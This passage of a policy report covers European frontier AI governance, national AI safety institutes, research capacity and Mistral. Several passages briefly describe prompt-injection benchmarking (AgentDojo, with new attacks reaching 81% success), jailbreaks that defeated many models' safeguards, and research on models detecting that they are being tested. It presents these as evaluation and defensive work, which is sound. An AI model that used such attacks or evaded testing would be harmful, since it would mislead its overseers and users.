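Of these bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which OpenAI supported, came closest to adopting the code. It would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill also excused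 models with no foreseeable material difference in risk from one already evaluated, much like the EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models. These provisions look like borrowing, but experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and in July Illinois signed a different bill, SB 315, into law.

Outside the EU and the United States, expectations that the safety chapter will serve as a template exceed its actual adoption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate the norms that would shape global expectations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that frontier developers had expressed interest in using the code as a worldwide baseline. South Korea's parliament passed a law with risk-management duties for very large models in December 2024, but the code was still an early draft then. The chapter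 may have spread further through company practice, since a company that evaluates Larch for Brussels releases the same model in Brazil. However, Brazil's government would not receive the Model Report and could not enforce the chapter.

### Is the chapter too weak or too heavy?

Critics who find the chapter too weak can point out that companies set their own tiers. Larch raised novices' success from 20% to 30%, which falls short of the doubling that its developer chose as its biological tier. A rival might set its tier at a gain of ten percentage points and would then have to treat an identical model as having reached it, yet both companies would be following the chapter. The law firm Paul, Weiss also notes that the drafters removed detail about risk frameworks from the final version and relied more on general principles, perhaps hoping that the market would settle on common requirements.

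The usual defence is that fixed numbers would go out of date as models and tests improve. Companies must also justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can compare developers' frameworks and challenge one that is unusually lax. This is a reasonable defence of the chapter as EU law if the Office's small safety unit has time to make the comparison, but it does not help two governments that have no regulator in common.

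Meta's complaint that the code is too burdensome had some support in the industry. During the drafting, companies objected that giving outside evaluators so much time, computing power and access went well beyond normal practice, though developers had voluntarily given AISI and CAISI unreleased models. The final text includes some concessions. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports, a model similar to one already assessed needs less new testing, and a company acting in good faith can deliver most of its Model Report up to 15 business days late. OpenAI asked California to accept the code, which suggests that it found the duties bearable, though it also stood to avoid a second set of rules.

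External checks seem to be the hardest part of the chapter to copy elsewhere. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but that it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. If companies could get an audit requirement removed from a state law, two governments that distrust each other would probably find it even easier to leave one out of a treaty.

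### A starting text for Washington and Beijing

The rules on incidents would be the easiest to reuse. The American proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents would need agreement on what counts as an incident and how fast to report it, and the chapter sets out both. It also allows companies to file a first report covering dates, harm, the model involved and their response, and to send the analysis of causes later. Governments could exchange these first reports without revealing much about how a model works.

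The list of risks would need to be shortened. Both countries have reasons to worry about biological weapons, major cyber attacks and loss of control. Manipulation would be harder to agree on, since each government could accuse the other of it, and even the American states left it out of their definitions of catastrophic risk. A mediator would do better to start with the first three risks than to let a dispute over manipulation sink the agreement.

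The code's forecasting requirement is also useful but gets little attention. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. If Washington and Beijing exchanged such forecasts, each would have some warning of what the other expected to build. But the forecasts would be of little use unless each side also explained its tiers.

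The chapter provides a procedure for setting the tiers but does not set them. The two governments could agree on one threshold, such as a doubling of novices' success, but they would then face the same arguments over test design as countries A and B. Or each could disclose its own threshold and promise to tell the other when a model crosses it. This second arrangement requires less trust and is closer to the chapter's current approach, but it would let either side set its threshold so high that no model ever reached it.

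The chapter's national security exception would be especially damaging in such a text. Companies must give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws require redactions. In Europe this may affect only a few passages. Between the United States and China, the dangerous capabilities are themselves matters of national security, so either government could classify the results the other most wanted to see. A mediator would have to replace the exception with a short list of facts that neither side may withhold, such as which tier a model has reached and who tested it.

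The chapter might also gain more support if it were not presented as European. The Trump administration dislikes EU digital rules, and no Chinese developer has signed the code. The Seoul commitments are much less detailed, but their first signatories included Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A mediator could start from those commitments and add deadlines and definitions from the chapter, without asking the US or Chinese government to adopt EU law.

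## What do France, Germany and other member states add?

Much of the EU's technical knowledge of AI is in its member states' cybersecurity agencies, research institutes and testing laboratories. France grouped four such bodies into a national institute in 2025, and Germany began building one in 2026. Both governments want to judge frontier models for themselves, as Britain does through AISI. So far they have mostly set up organisations, and neither institute is known for a major test of a frontier model.

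### INESIA: four bodies and no payroll

France launched INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), from the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls the institute a first in Europe. The claim is true only if Europe excludes Britain, whose institute dates from 2023.

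LNE (2025) lists the four members as LNE itself (a public testing laboratory), the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN (an economy ministry centre of expertise on digital regulation). Two government offices steer them, the SGDSN (the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security) and the DGE (the economy ministry's directorate for business).

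INESIA has no legal personality, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview from the time of the launch. The government created no new entity, and INESIA's members follow a common strategy. This was quick and cheap, but it means INESIA cannot employ anyone or sign a contract. If Anthropic wanted to lend INESIA an unreleased model, one of the four members would have to sign the agreement and take responsibility for any leak. INESIA's size is also hard to determine because the people who do its work are on other organisations' payrolls.

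Those organisations have plenty of relevant experience. LNE has specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. Most of them probably concerned much narrower systems than today's frontier models. Still, a measurement laboratory knows how to define a test in advance and state its margin of error, which country C's institute had to do in the bioweapon dispute. ANSSI knows how real attackers behave. But none of the four is a biological institute, so INESIA would need outside help, perhaps from the Institut Pasteur, to test whether a model helps people make pathogens.

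In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports. France 2030, a national investment plan, funds it. The programme's budget is almost 50% more than the AI Office's whole tender, but less than a fifth of AISI's annual spending. Because the money is for research, the programme should improve testing methods before it produces assessments of particular models. INESIA has no well-known equivalent of AISI's published work on GPT-6 Astra or the Mythos models, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

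### Germany's institute in its first months

In March 2025, Germany and Italy were the only G7 countries still outside the international network of AI safety institutes. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) urged Berlin to join. Claude Mythos made the issue urgent. The German government did not get access to the model at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, while the public debated whether criminals could use it against the country's banks.

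Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety institute. The industry association Bitkom says Germany is explicitly modelling it on AISI, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The institute's tasks include assessing the risks of AI and reviewing laws for crises, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

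*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The institute is virtual for now, and its core comes from two existing agencies. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety. The core was working by early August, and on 31 August the government formally announced the institute and gave it a seat in Berlin. The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to Invest in Berlin.

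The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. In a second phase, the government plans to add staff, cover more subjects and study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. Interest groups want the institute to work on the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of loss of control, as AISI does. Pralle and colleagues would add specialised models such as genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences and might help someone design a pathogen. This would benefit Europe because a model that only handles DNA may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act, and the AI Office might then have no authority to examine it.

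The government has not settled the institute's legal form, which will largely determine whom it can hire. German federal law normally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, by one industry estimate. Bitkom's position paper *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a law that exempts the institute from this pay rule.

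Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the new institute as a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. Germany has done this before with SPRIND, its agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and carry over 30% of its annual allocation. Proposals for the institute's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to AISI's. At €60 million, a similar rule would let the institute keep €18 million for the following year, which would help if an important model came out in January instead of November.

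The government, as sole owner, would appoint the company's director and could issue instructions. Pralle and colleagues see this control as keeping the institute democratically accountable. A foreign government asked to accept the institute's findings would probably like the control less, unless the law barred ministers from giving instructions about test results.

Germany's federal states have argued mostly about where to put the country's AI security institute. Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time, and Munich, Darmstadt and others also wanted it. Berlin has it for the first phase, but the location for the second is undecided. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, considers other open questions far more consequential, including what happens when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk. That question is critical for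 a mediator, because researchers who found a danger in an American model might have to choose between warning the developer, the chancellor, the AI Office and the rest of the world, and so far no public rule sets the order.

A more immediate problem is that both parent agencies are regulators. BNetzA is the centre of Germany's enforcement of the AI Act, and it can ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. A developer might therefore worry that anything it showed the institute in confidence would lead to a formal request from Brussels. Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold anything about a particular developer. The BSI has said that the institute will have no regulatory role, which helps. But in October 2026 its president, Claudia Plattner, accused AI companies of being lax about security and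 called their voluntary commitments inadequate, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. She may well be right, but her agency now needs the same companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### Spain, Italy and the market supervisors

Most other member states have a body that supervises AI but none that tests it. In 2023, Spain created AESIA, the EU's first agency devoted to supervising AI, by royal decree and based it in A Coruña. It advises companies on the AI Act and checks how they and public bodies in Spain use AI. Italy gave the main supervisory job to its national cybersecurity agency in 2025.

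A supervisor like AESIA might check whether software that ranks job applicants treats women fairly. It would not normally check whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power grid, which would require staff with quite different skills. AESIA could therefore contribute to a dispute over discrimination, but it would have little to offer on a frontier model's weapons knowledge.

| Body | Legal basis | Staff | Access to frontier models | Published tests of dangerous capabilities |
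|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA (France) | Government decision, no legal personality | Work for its four members | No early access known | None known |
| German institute | National Security Council decision, no law of its own yet | Core from BSI and BNetzA | No early access known; government lacked Mythos at first | None known |
| AESIA (Spain) | Royal decree of 2023 | Its own officials | Can request information through the AI Office | None known; supervises uses of AI |
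| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | About 40 in the safety unit | Can demand it by law | None known |

### How the national bodies fit with the AI Office

Only the AI Office, acting for the Commission, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk product and the developer will not supply information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 of the AI Act lets the authority ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. Spain's AESIA could learn something about a frontier model this way, but only as much as its investigation required.

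The national testing institutes have a different justification. National security remains each member state's responsibility, while the Act's definition of systemic risk concerns the EU market as a whole. If a model were unusually good at attacking software that only German banks use, the AI Office might reasonably judge that this was not a systemic risk for the Union, but the German government would still want to know about it.

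The AI Office could also appoint the national institutes as outside experts for Article 92 evaluations. ANSSI and the BSI have the cybersecurity knowledge that the Office now buys from contractors, and they have no commercial reason to please a developer. But an institute that helped the Commission build a case against OpenAI would be unlikely to get early access to OpenAI's next model. France and Germany would have to decide which role they valued more, or assign the two roles to different people and convince developers that the separation was real.

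*KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Germany and many other countries backed an international call for mandatory safety tests and independent checks of the most capable models. If tests were mandatory, the institutes would not have to ask for access. Within the EU, though, the Commission has the power to require such tests, so Germany is in effect calling for a power that its own institute is not meant to have.

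### More testers, more voices

National institutes can know things that neither developers nor the AI Office know. CEPA points out that such bodies have access to national security information that frontier companies lack, such as which groups are trying to obtain a weapon and what is holding them back. This information improves threat models. INESIA can presumably get it through the SGDSN and ANSSI. The German institute will have to wait for some of it, since Bitkom's paper treats access to classified material as a medium-term goal that needs a new law.

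Several testers can also catch one another's mistakes. Suppose each institute has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. Three institutes working independently would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). If they all ran the same tests, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance that all three miss one could stay close to 30%. France and Germany would therefore add much more to Europe's knowledge by writing their own tests than by running AISI's open-source ones, although writing tests costs more and takes longer. A new institute will be tempted to start with the open-source tests, which are sensible for training staff.

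Staff are the scarcest resource. If Germany spent half of a €60 million budget on people who cost €150,000 each, it could employ 200 of them, five times as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit. Few Europeans have tested a frontier model, so some of the first recruits would probably come from Brussels. The EU might still gain, because higher pay in Berlin could bring back specialists who had left for London or California. But the AI Office would have fewer people who could use its legal powers well, at least for a while.

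Even some supporters of a German AI safety institute worry about duplication. Kevin Baum, who helped write an early concept for one, is quoted in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* warning against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. He wanted an umbrella organisation for existing bodies, with links to standard-setters, frontier companies and the authorities. CEPA sees the same risk internationally, where a developer could face overlapping evaluations with different standards.

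Foreign officials face a similar problem within a single country. France now has INESIA for evaluation and Ariane, a new authority that shapes how public institutions use AI, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. An official in Beijing with a question about a dangerous model could understandably contact the wrong one.

### Paris, Berlin or Brussels?

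Britain's AI institute has ties with Inria and Germany but apparently no agreement with the AI Office. This is the best evidence about whom an outside government would choose to work with, but it comes from only one country, and a friendly one.

Developers have behaved differently, with OpenAI and Anthropic giving their strongest cyber models to ENISA, an EU agency. The EU institutions in Brussels are the only European ones that matter when companies' legal duties are at stake.

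The American government may not want to deal with any of the three. *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it refused to let the two companies submit their newest models to independent evaluation, and wanted access first. The refusal was not absolute, since AISI still tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release later in the autumn. But if even London's access depends on American goodwill, two institutes with no record of testing such models will probably have to wait longer.

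China would probably find it easiest to start with France, which is outside the Five Eyes and whose president issued a joint declaration on AI with the Chinese president in May 2024. But the declaration was political and is little evidence of whether Chinese scientists would trust a French test. They would notice that a defence secretariat steers INESIA and that a national security council created the German institute. The AI Office has the advantage of having no intelligence service behind it, though it is not prosecuting any Chinese company and has not yet shown Beijing any findings.

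The choice would matter less if the European bodies agreed on their answers, but they have no obvious way to ensure they do. Suppose countries A and B both approached Europe about the bioweapon, and INESIA ran a computer-based test while the German institute ran a small laboratory trial. The two could easily reach different results, as the uplift studies of February 2026 did. If B then cited the French result and A cited the German one, the AI Office, the only one of the three bodies with the power to demand better evidence, would have to explain which member state was wrong.

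## How strong is continental Europe in AI safety and evaluation research?

The AI Office and the new French and German institutes need people who can test frontier models, many of whom come from research. Continental Europe (here, the EU plus Switzerland) has many AI researchers but few organisations that specialise in such testing. Its standing depends heavily on what counts as safety research and who counts as European.

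### Papers and citations

The largest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of the American research centre CSET. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Authors at European organisations contributed to 18% of them and to 17% of the most-cited 10%. The American shares were 30% and 44%. Europe is about as strong in safety as in AI research as a whole, where European authors contributed to 19% of the most-cited articles, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. ETO doesn't explain which countries it counts as European, and if Britain is among them, the continent's own share is lower.

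ETO's *AI safety* gives newer country figures for 2019 to 2024. The last column below shows the share of each country's articles that were among the most-cited 10%.

| Country | Safety articles | In the most-cited tenth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| France | 1,159 | Under 100 | Under 9% |
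| Italy | 1,047 | 100 | 9.6% |

Germany publishes slightly more articles than Britain, but German articles are only about as likely as the average article to be among the most cited tenth. The Technical University of Munich is the only continental organisation among the ten that publish the most, and it is not in the top ten for highly cited articles.

ETO defines safety research very broadly, as any research that helps AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. A paper on bias in credit scoring would count, and so would one on self-driving cars that misread road signs in the rain.

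Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) searched papers from six leading AI conferences for keywords linked to "responsible AI", which covers privacy and fairness as well as safety. In 2025, Chinese organisations contributed to 812 such papers, American ones to 394, British ones to 103 and German ones to 68. Italy, with 29, was the only other European country in the top ten. Europe's output fell for the second year in a row, but this decline may not be real. The American figure halved in one year, from 788, while the total number of papers rose by 19%, and a swing that large makes the method look unreliable.

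Conference paper counts are a poor measure of a country's expertise in testing AI models. For the forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model classified 55,794 papers from three leading conferences between 2019 and 2026 by their titles and abstracts. It counted 2,328 as safety research, meaning work on frontier risks and misaligned models. Only 55 of those were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and three were about biological risk. Evaluators often publish in reports and preprints instead, or keep their work secret. A country could therefore have excellent experts at testing models for bioweapons risk and barely appear in the conference figures.

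### A count anyone can repeat

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of scientific evidence for governments, lists its writers and their workplaces. The latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names 33 writers besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Nine have senior roles as lead writers, chapter leads or core writers, and the other 24 form a wider writing group.

| Workplaces counted as European | All 33 writers | The nine senior writers |
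|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 (15%) | 4 (44%) |
| EU and Switzerland | 5 (15%) | 4 (44%) |
| EU, Switzerland and Britain | 16 (48%) | 5 (56%) |

The five in the EU are Carina Prunkl of Inria, Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI in Paris, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center in Berlin and Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University. The list gives no location for two independent writers and one at Telic Research, a small organisation, so the table counts them as working outside Europe. If all three worked in Britain, the last row would rise to 19 writers, or 58%.

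The continent is far better represented among the senior writers than in the wider group, where Velasco is its only member. Adding Britain more than triples the total. Only three of the 11 British writers work at universities, and the rest come from bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The continent also has strong universities but far fewer organisations of this kind.

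The count probably overstates Britain's strength, because AISI staff make up much of the report's secretariat and naturally know researchers in London and Oxford best. It is also small, so each person accounts for three percentage points. Switzerland's share is zero, although Swiss researchers have built tests that the American government uses.

Counting by nationality could raise or lower the result. The report also has 24 senior advisers, four of whom (17%) work at organisations in the EU. Adding Marietje Schaake, who is Dutch but works at Stanford, makes five (21%), and there may be others like her. But foreigners who work in Europe would no longer count.

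Foreign nationals are numerous in AI as a whole. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to nationality. It reports that only 49.8% of AI professionals in Germany and 35.8% of those in Switzerland took their first degree in the country where they work. By this measure, a count by nationality would keep about 36 of every 100 people in the Swiss AI workforce, then add Swiss people working abroad.

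The relevant count depends on the purpose. The AI Office, which can hire only EU citizens, should care about nationality. Officials in Beijing who receive a test result will probably care more about the institution that produced it and that institution's funders.

### The main centres

ETH Zurich is known for research on attacks against AI models. Its most useful contribution to evaluation is probably AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues released in 2024. AgentDojo gives an AI agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill or sorting email, and hides an attacker's instructions in some of the data the agent reads. It records whether the agent finishes the task and whether it follows the attacker's instructions.

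CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results in January 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American testers then worked with colleagues from the British institute on new attacks, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. The US institute evidently thought the Swiss tool good enough to build on. But the two government institutes supplied the skill that exposed the model's weakness, and someone who had only run the benchmark as published would have thought the model much safer than it was.

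In 2024, Andriushchenko and two colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne got past the safeguards of many leading models with fairly simple prompts that they adapted to each model.

Andriushchenko has since moved to Tübingen, Germany, home to the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He leads one of three ELLIS groups that work on safety, and he studies how to evaluate AI agents. Sahar Abdelnabi's group studies how agents cooperate and how to secure them, and Jonas Geiping's works on safe and efficient learning. All three researchers also have posts at the Max Planck Institute.

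Britain is paying for some of continental Europe's AI safety research. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) announced a two-year grant to fund five full-time researchers studying how models detect that they are being tested. This evaluation awareness is one of AISI's hardest problems, so the grant is better evidence of Tübingen's standing than a citation count. The group plans to publish its benchmarks and code, which the EU's AI Office could use without asking the UK for access.

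Inria is better known for machine learning in general than for safety. In 2010 its researchers took over the leadership of scikit-learn and made the first public release of this software library, which data scientists now use worldwide. Building a tool that others trust is an achievement, but it is little evidence that Inria could find a flaw in a frontier model.

Paris also has two small specialist organisations. PRISM Eval builds software that searches automatically for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. For the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it tested 41 models and found a reliable way past the safeguards of 37. SaferAI models risks and rates how well AI companies manage them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, averages SaferAI's ratings with two others to give each big developer a safety score.

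SaferAI also won the contract to review AISI's risk assessment methods. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, awarded it on 2 October 2025. The award notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), records a single bid. DSIT didn't advertise the contract, saying that for technical reasons only one supplier could do the work.

This is a striking endorsement, since AISI could have asked almost anyone in London or Oxford, but it shouldn't carry too much weight. The price is about 0.1% of AISI's annual budget, and a direct award is a convenient way to buy a small piece of work. DSIT was also paying for SaferAI's judgement about methods, which is a different skill from testing a frontier model.

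### Whose money?

The Tübingen grant comes from AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

At least two of the 60 grants are partly or wholly in the EU, according to the winners' own announcements. One is the Tübingen grant. The other, announced in TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), is shared by Smolin, of the Toulouse School of Economics, and Piotr Dworczak, of Northwestern University. By comparison, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) counts four Canadian projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that professors from that one department are on two. These are minimum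 figures, because not every winner issues a press release.

Continental researchers had little part in steering the fund. AISI names seven expert advisers, most of them at North American universities and none at a continental institution. Europeans also cannot count on the money continuing. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though other academic grants should follow.

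The main private funder, Open Philanthropy, is American. It funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In the conference count of 2,328 safety papers, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. Inria's new €13.5 million programme is larger than Open Philanthropy's 2024 total, so France could become a serious funder, at least of its own researchers.

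Foreign money helps build European expertise but complicates its use in mediation. Even if a Tübingen group's finding about an American model were excellent science, a Chinese official could point out that the British government and OpenAI had helped pay for the group's work. A mediator would do better to fund the relevant researchers with European money well before a dispute begins.

### Too few people or too few employers?

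European AI researchers have long moved to London and the United States. Europe has about 30% more AI talent per head than the United States and nearly three times as much as China, according to figures cited in Euronews' *The AI brain drain* (2026). But Europe loses far more senior people than it gains, mostly to the United States, Britain and the Gulf.

Europe may now be gaining more AI talent from the United States than it loses to it. Using online career profiles up to September 2025, Pal and colleagues at the Berlin think tank Interface found a net flow towards Europe for the first time in years. They suggest that American visa policy may be one reason, including a new $100,000 fee for the H-1B visas that many foreign engineers use. Germany now has more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers, over 3,000 of them in Munich. Its total is the fourth-largest in the world in data that exclude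 China.

The national changes look too large to take at face value. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports from the same data that the number of AI researchers and engineers grew in a year by 65% in Germany and 87% in the Netherlands, and fell by 45% in France. French visas for salaried workers fell by only about 16% over roughly the same period. A language model sorted the profiles into job types, so some of the change may come from how people describe their work or how the model classifies it. The data also cover everyone who develops advanced AI, and safety specialists are a small fraction of them, of unknown size.

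Some experts think Europe has too few people. Siddhi Pal told Transformer in 2025 that even if there were capacity to hire more, the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small. An article in Fortune (2025) argues that the European diaspora is only a small part of the AI workforce that moves between countries, so persuading Europeans to come home would add few people.

Bruegel's *How much research talent could Europe grab from the US* (2025) sounds more hopeful, reporting that up to a fifth of researchers at top American universities once studied in Europe. The two claims are compatible because Bruegel's figure isn't limited to AI and includes people of any nationality, many of whom the AI Office could not employ.

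Others blame a lack of employers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, argues that European universities train exceptional AI researchers, who then leave for Silicon Valley, London or Beijing because Europe scatters its money and jobs. Frontier research benefits from concentrating skilled people and computing power in one place. On this view, another scholarship programme would mostly train people who then leave for companies such as Google DeepMind.

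For model evaluation, the lack of employers seems to be the bigger problem. By August 2025, about two years after its launch, AISI employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. Its technical staff equal only about 0.6% of Germany's AI researchers and engineers. Its recruits didn't all need years of experience testing frontier models for a government, because hardly anyone in the world had that.

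But the first few senior researchers are harder to find than the next hundred hires. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, which was already in London. Berlin and Paris have fewer such people nearby and would probably have to bring some back from Britain or the United States. Good posts can apparently attract them, since Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko both started in Tübingen in autumn 2025. A testing institute would have more trouble recruiting them than a research institute does, because much of its best work would be too sensitive to publish.

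## Does it matter that Europe has Mistral?

Mistral AI is the EU's best-known developer of large general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch, formerly at Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly at Meta. It employs people who have trained a large model, and few people at Europe's testing bodies have that experience. A mediator could use their knowledge, but Mistral's models are well behind the frontier and the company competes with American and Chinese developers.

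### Probably seven months behind

Mistral released a preview of its newest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each token. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Large 4 scores 26 on the index (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*), and the leading model scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The other American and Chinese scores below come from a slightly earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

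| Model | Country | Open weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | No | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Yes | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | Yes | 5 |

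Large 4 is a huge improvement on Medium 3.5, but Opus 5.5 scores 35 even at its lowest effort setting.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a related index to measure the lag in days, by finding the first proprietary model to reach each open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

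Mistral was probably at least seven months behind the frontier in early December. This rough estimate is based on an older Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind when its weights were released. If that release came by the end of July, when AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3, then K3 matched a model that was on sale by late April. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that in October, Large 4 still ranked below open models from Moonshot and three other Chinese companies. The gap is smaller in coding, where Mistral's own figures put Large 4 ahead of K3.

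A seven-month lag is serious, but it doesn't necessarily disqualify anyone. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have also trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, yet both sides still treat China as an AI power.

Mistral has much less computing power than its American rivals. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called the 10-megawatt cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), says that training took about two months and that Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion. That round is about 40 times AISI's annual budget.

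These figures are enough for a rough estimate of training compute. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, a bit under half its theoretical speed, then 60 days of training took:

3,800 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Mistral Large 4 was trained with twice the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Mistral has signed the whole Code of Practice, so it presumably has to give the AI Office a Model Report on Large 4, just as OpenAI does for its largest models. That helps a European mediator a little, because it is harder to accuse Europe of writing rules only for foreign companies.

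### Advice from people who train models

Large 4 shows why a mediator who proposes terms would benefit from an engineer's advice. Between the preview and the release, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Mistral reports that this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. If an agreement had required testing only at the end of the main training run, the tests would have missed this improvement.

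Yet the model's overall Intelligence Index score rose by just one point, from 25 to 26. A clause requiring a full retest after every such change would waste a lot of work. Someone who had run this kind of training could suggest a better rule, perhaps a quick test of the skills the extra training targeted, followed by a full retest only if those skills had improved sharply.

Europe already has ways to get this advice. Mensch joined the French government's committee on generative AI in 2023, and European developers took part in the Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which the AI Office first convened in April 2026. But both groups focused mainly on how to build AI and benefit from it, so their work is little evidence that Mistral's staff have helped officials judge a dangerous model. The founders' inside knowledge of DeepMind and Meta is also more than three years old.

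### Practising on a local company

European testers can practise on any open-weight model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable than Mistral Large 4. A local developer helps because its staff can explain odd results and provide versions that the public never gets.

Mistral has already done some of this. Before it released the weights, it let "state authorities", cybersecurity companies and other vetted partners test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is close to the access that the institute in the bioweapon dispute needed. Mistral didn't name the authorities, so it is unclear whether they included INESIA's members or the BSI. Any findings would be more useful to other Europeans if published.

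Practice on Large 4 would also be cheap. Artificial Analysis paid about $2 per task to test it and about $27 per task for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, running 200 tasks ten times each would cost about $4,000 on Large 4 and $53,000 on Fable 5.2. A small team could afford to make mistakes on Large 4 and redo the work.

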